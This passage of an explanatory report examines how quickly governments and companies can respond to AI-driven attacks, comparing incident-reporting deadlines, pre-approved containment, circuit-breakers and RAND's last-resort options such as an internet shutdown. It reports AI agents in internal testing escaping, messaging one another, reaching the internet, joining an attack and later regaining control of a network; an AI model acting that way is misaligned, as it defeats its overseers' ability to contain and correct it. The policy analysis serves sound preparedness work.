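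flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his conclusions but criticises his use of evidence. Hutchins accepts figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how quickly intruders move from one machine to the next (29 minutes on average and 27 seconds at the fastest), but he rejects the company's figure for how many attacks involve AI, although both come from the same data. The objection is fair, but it weakens only his claim that attackers' speed has little to do with AI. Dividing a network works regardless of who is attacking it.

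Defences of this kind help because they work without anyone having to respond. If one section of a network cannot reach another, a worm stops at the boundary even if nobody has noticed it. The experiment did not include these defences, but the paper reporting it recommends them. Real attacks also provide some evidence, as the FBI records that security software blocked attempts by attackers using ARTEX to move on to the servers that control a victim's network. CISA's advice for November was mostly what it had advised for years, such as patching quickly, dividing networks and putting fewer systems on the internet.

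This view assumes that owners will apply the defences, but many had not installed the patches that would have stopped Slammer and WannaCry. Each of those worms needed machines with a particular flaw left unpatched, while an adaptive worm can use any weakness it finds. It would therefore have more potential victims, which would raise the contact rate β.

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that organisations could no longer rely on being overlooked because they were small or unusual, as agents make it cheap to examine everyone. He recommends removing every service that people do not need. He also said that an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to switch off a working system can still take an hour, a delay that better detection would not shorten.

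John Harmon of Elastic, a company that sells security software, told MeriTalk that people alone cannot respond quickly enough and that AI should sort alerts and start responses, with people overseeing the critical decisions. Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after first infecting a machine. The company would profit from this change, but Hutchins's list also includes automatic isolation of infected machines, so both sides accept that some responses should not wait for a person.

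### Reporting within a day

Most proposals for AI emergencies would shorten only one part of the response. Reporting rules would shorten the time between a developer discovering an incident and a government hearing of it. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the AI system, and require other developers to make changes as well. He modelled the scheme on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

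*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes deadlines that lawmakers and regulators have already written. The table lists them beside Ortega's proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Deadline | Incidents it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
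| EU code of practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Any event that weakens the developer's case that its system is safe |

A 24-hour reporting deadline would have cut 28 of the 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, and a five-day deadline would have cut 24. Neither would have helped OpenAI find the break-in in its records sooner. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nobody's life was at risk. A deadline also helps only if someone reads the report promptly, which did not happen at Services Australia.

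For the Hugging Face attack, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the day after discovering it, so a 24-hour deadline counted from that discovery would have saved no time. Under Ortega's definition, however, the company might have had to report in late May, when staff first saw agents messaging one another and reaching the internet. That would have given an agency about six weeks' warning.

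Ortega's scheme covers only systems that the public can already use, but the attack happened during internal testing. He notes that companies could also write safety cases for internal use. Even so, staff who thought the agents' behaviour was a fault in a test might not have reported it.

The FBI is trying to speed up reporting without a new law. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, a six-step approach that FBI director Kash Patel announced on 1 December. Countershift is meant to help organisations prepare for attacks, respond faster and report possible intrusions to people who can act immediately, but it can do little about an attack that the victim has not noticed.

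### Deciding in advance

Other proposals would remove the time people spend deciding what to do. CISA advised organisations in November to name the people who may carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and tested. This would shorten the hour that Roth describes. Saving the full hour would make little difference against a worm that doubles daily, but it is half the doubling time of a worm that doubles every two hours.

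In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a falling stock market. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends measures that officials authorise in stages, starting with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, then shutting down networks and computing centres, and finally cutting off electricity.

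A circuit-breaker might have helped OpenAI in June, when an employee advised that a test could continue despite an alert. It would have stopped the test automatically, whatever the employee advised, although OpenAI could still have restarted it. But automatic stops also interrupt harmless work whenever the alarm is false.

Under Gruetzemacher's framework, the choice between automatic and authorised measures depends on knowing whether an AI system means to resist. Responders may not know that for weeks, as the differing accounts of the Hugging Face agents' motive show. If officials had to settle the motive first, the framework would bring back the kind of delay that attribution causes. They could avoid this by using the automatic measures in every case and deciding afterwards whether to authorise the drastic ones.

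He argues more persuasively that, after containment, responders should remove the threat before lifting restrictions, because copies may lie dormant on other devices and start again. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale in July, when agents regained control of its network using material that earlier agents had left there.

Chinese planners also try to settle decisions early. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Zhang and colleagues, and technical guidance from that September divides the response into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers also say in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. If a developer had promised to stop a test when its agents escaped, and kept that promise, it would have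 less to discuss when an escape happened.

### RAND's emergency plans and last resorts

RAND, an American research institute, has published several studies of AI emergencies, which Gruetzemacher summarises. Somani and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for preparing for a loss of control, emphasising organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that governments urgently need such plans and outline how to start.

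Better preparation would mainly save the time organisations spend working out who does what. If a worm doubled daily, the three hours the health service took to settle who would lead the WannaCry response would matter little, but the 14 days before the Exchange coordination group met would matter a great deal. Rehearsals could probably remove most of both delays, so this is one of the cheaper proposals.

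A third RAND study, by Vermeer (2025), examines three technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide: specialised AI tools that would act against it, an internet shutdown, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area.

An internet shutdown would address the case where the model runs on infected machines and no company can switch it off. It would not shorten the early delays, because no government would consider it until slower measures had failed. It would also need the agreement of many governments and network companies, and the European Union took three years to agree even on sanctions over NotPetya.

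The shutdown would also hinder the defenders, because owners could not receive advice or download patches without a connection. An electromagnetic pulse would probably do far more harm than any of the attacks so far. It makes sense to consider one only against an AI system that threatened a catastrophe, and officials would need very good evidence of that threat first.

Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the damage a shutdown would do by preparing in advance, for instance by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Decision-makers who expected a shutdown to do less harm would be more willing to order one in time. The French and Dutch governments were able to take websites offline in October 2026 partly because the inconvenience was bearable.

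These plans would do little to find an AI system that nobody had noticed. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that the response should work even if both are poor. That may be true of a disaster on the scale he has in mind, which people could hardly miss, but not of an intrusion like SolarWinds, where even a prompt directive came months after the intruders had got in.
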